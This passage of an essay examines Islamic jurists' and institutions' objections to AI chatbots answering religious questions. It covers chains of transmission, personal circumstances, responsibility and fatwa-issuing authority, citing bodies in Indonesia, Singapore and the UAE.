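| The speaker lacks piety, a teacher or a chain of transmission | İttihadul Ulema, Indonesia's religious affairs ministry | Yes as a fatwa, but jurists disagree about reports |
| The answer overlooks the person's situation | İttihadul Ulema, al-Sharif | Only when the ruling depends on that situation |
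| Nobody bears responsibility for the answer | Indonesia's religious affairs ministry | Yes, unless a person or institution accepts it |
| The speaker has no authority to issue fatwas | Muhammadiyah, the UAE | Yes, if the answer counts as a fatwa |

NU objects that no one can guarantee an AI's answers, and that could remain true even if the model were accurate. A follower in Jakarta needs some reason to believe the report, such as published tests or the endorsement of scholars he trusts. If he had that, NU's stated reason for the ban would no longer apply. This objection is the only one of the five that better technology could remove almost entirely.

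The missing chain of transmission matters less for a report of a ruling than the Indonesian ministry's headline suggests, because Ibn al-Humam accepted a well-known book in place of a chain. A model that shows the relevant page of such a book meets his condition about the source. However, Rabbani holds that even a mere transmitter must be morally upright, and a model's accuracy cannot settle whether he is right.

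*AI, Authority, and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, an essay published by Singapore's Islamic Religious Council (MUIS), raises a related worry about intention. It considers the idea that an ordinary device becomes religious when people use it for a religious purpose, as a loudspeaker does when it carries the call to prayer. Someone consulted for the essay did not accept that this extends to AI. Listeners can know that the person behind a loudspeaker or radio has the right intention, but they have no such assurance about a chatbot's text. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate summary. It would apply less, or not at all, to a passage that the model merely displays, because a jurist wrote it intending to explain God's law.

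The force of İttihadul Ulema's objection about personal circumstances depends on the question, not on the AI system answering it. An accurate report of the school's ruling is enough for a Hanafi at home who asks about rain, but not for a husband who asks about his marriage after losing his temper. The objection therefore supports a ban on AI verdicts about marriages much better than a ban on reports about rain.

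Responsibility is partly a safeguard against error, so it would matter less if AI reports contained no errors, but somebody would still have to answer when a follower applied a correct rule to the wrong case. Layli cites Ayu Purwarianti, an AI expert at the Bandung Institute of Technology, who holds that the user is the first person responsible for using information from AI. Al-Sharif holds the mufti wholly responsible for a fatwa. With a general chatbot there is no mufti to take that responsibility, and on Purwarianti's view it falls first on the layperson, who asked because he could not judge the matter himself.

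Institutional authority depends least on whether the answer is correct. Even if Muhammadiyah's council agreed with every word of a ChatHPT answer, the answer would not be an official fatwa until the council adopted it. In the UAE, an unlicensed person who gives private fatwas to the public can be fined even if every one of them is correct.
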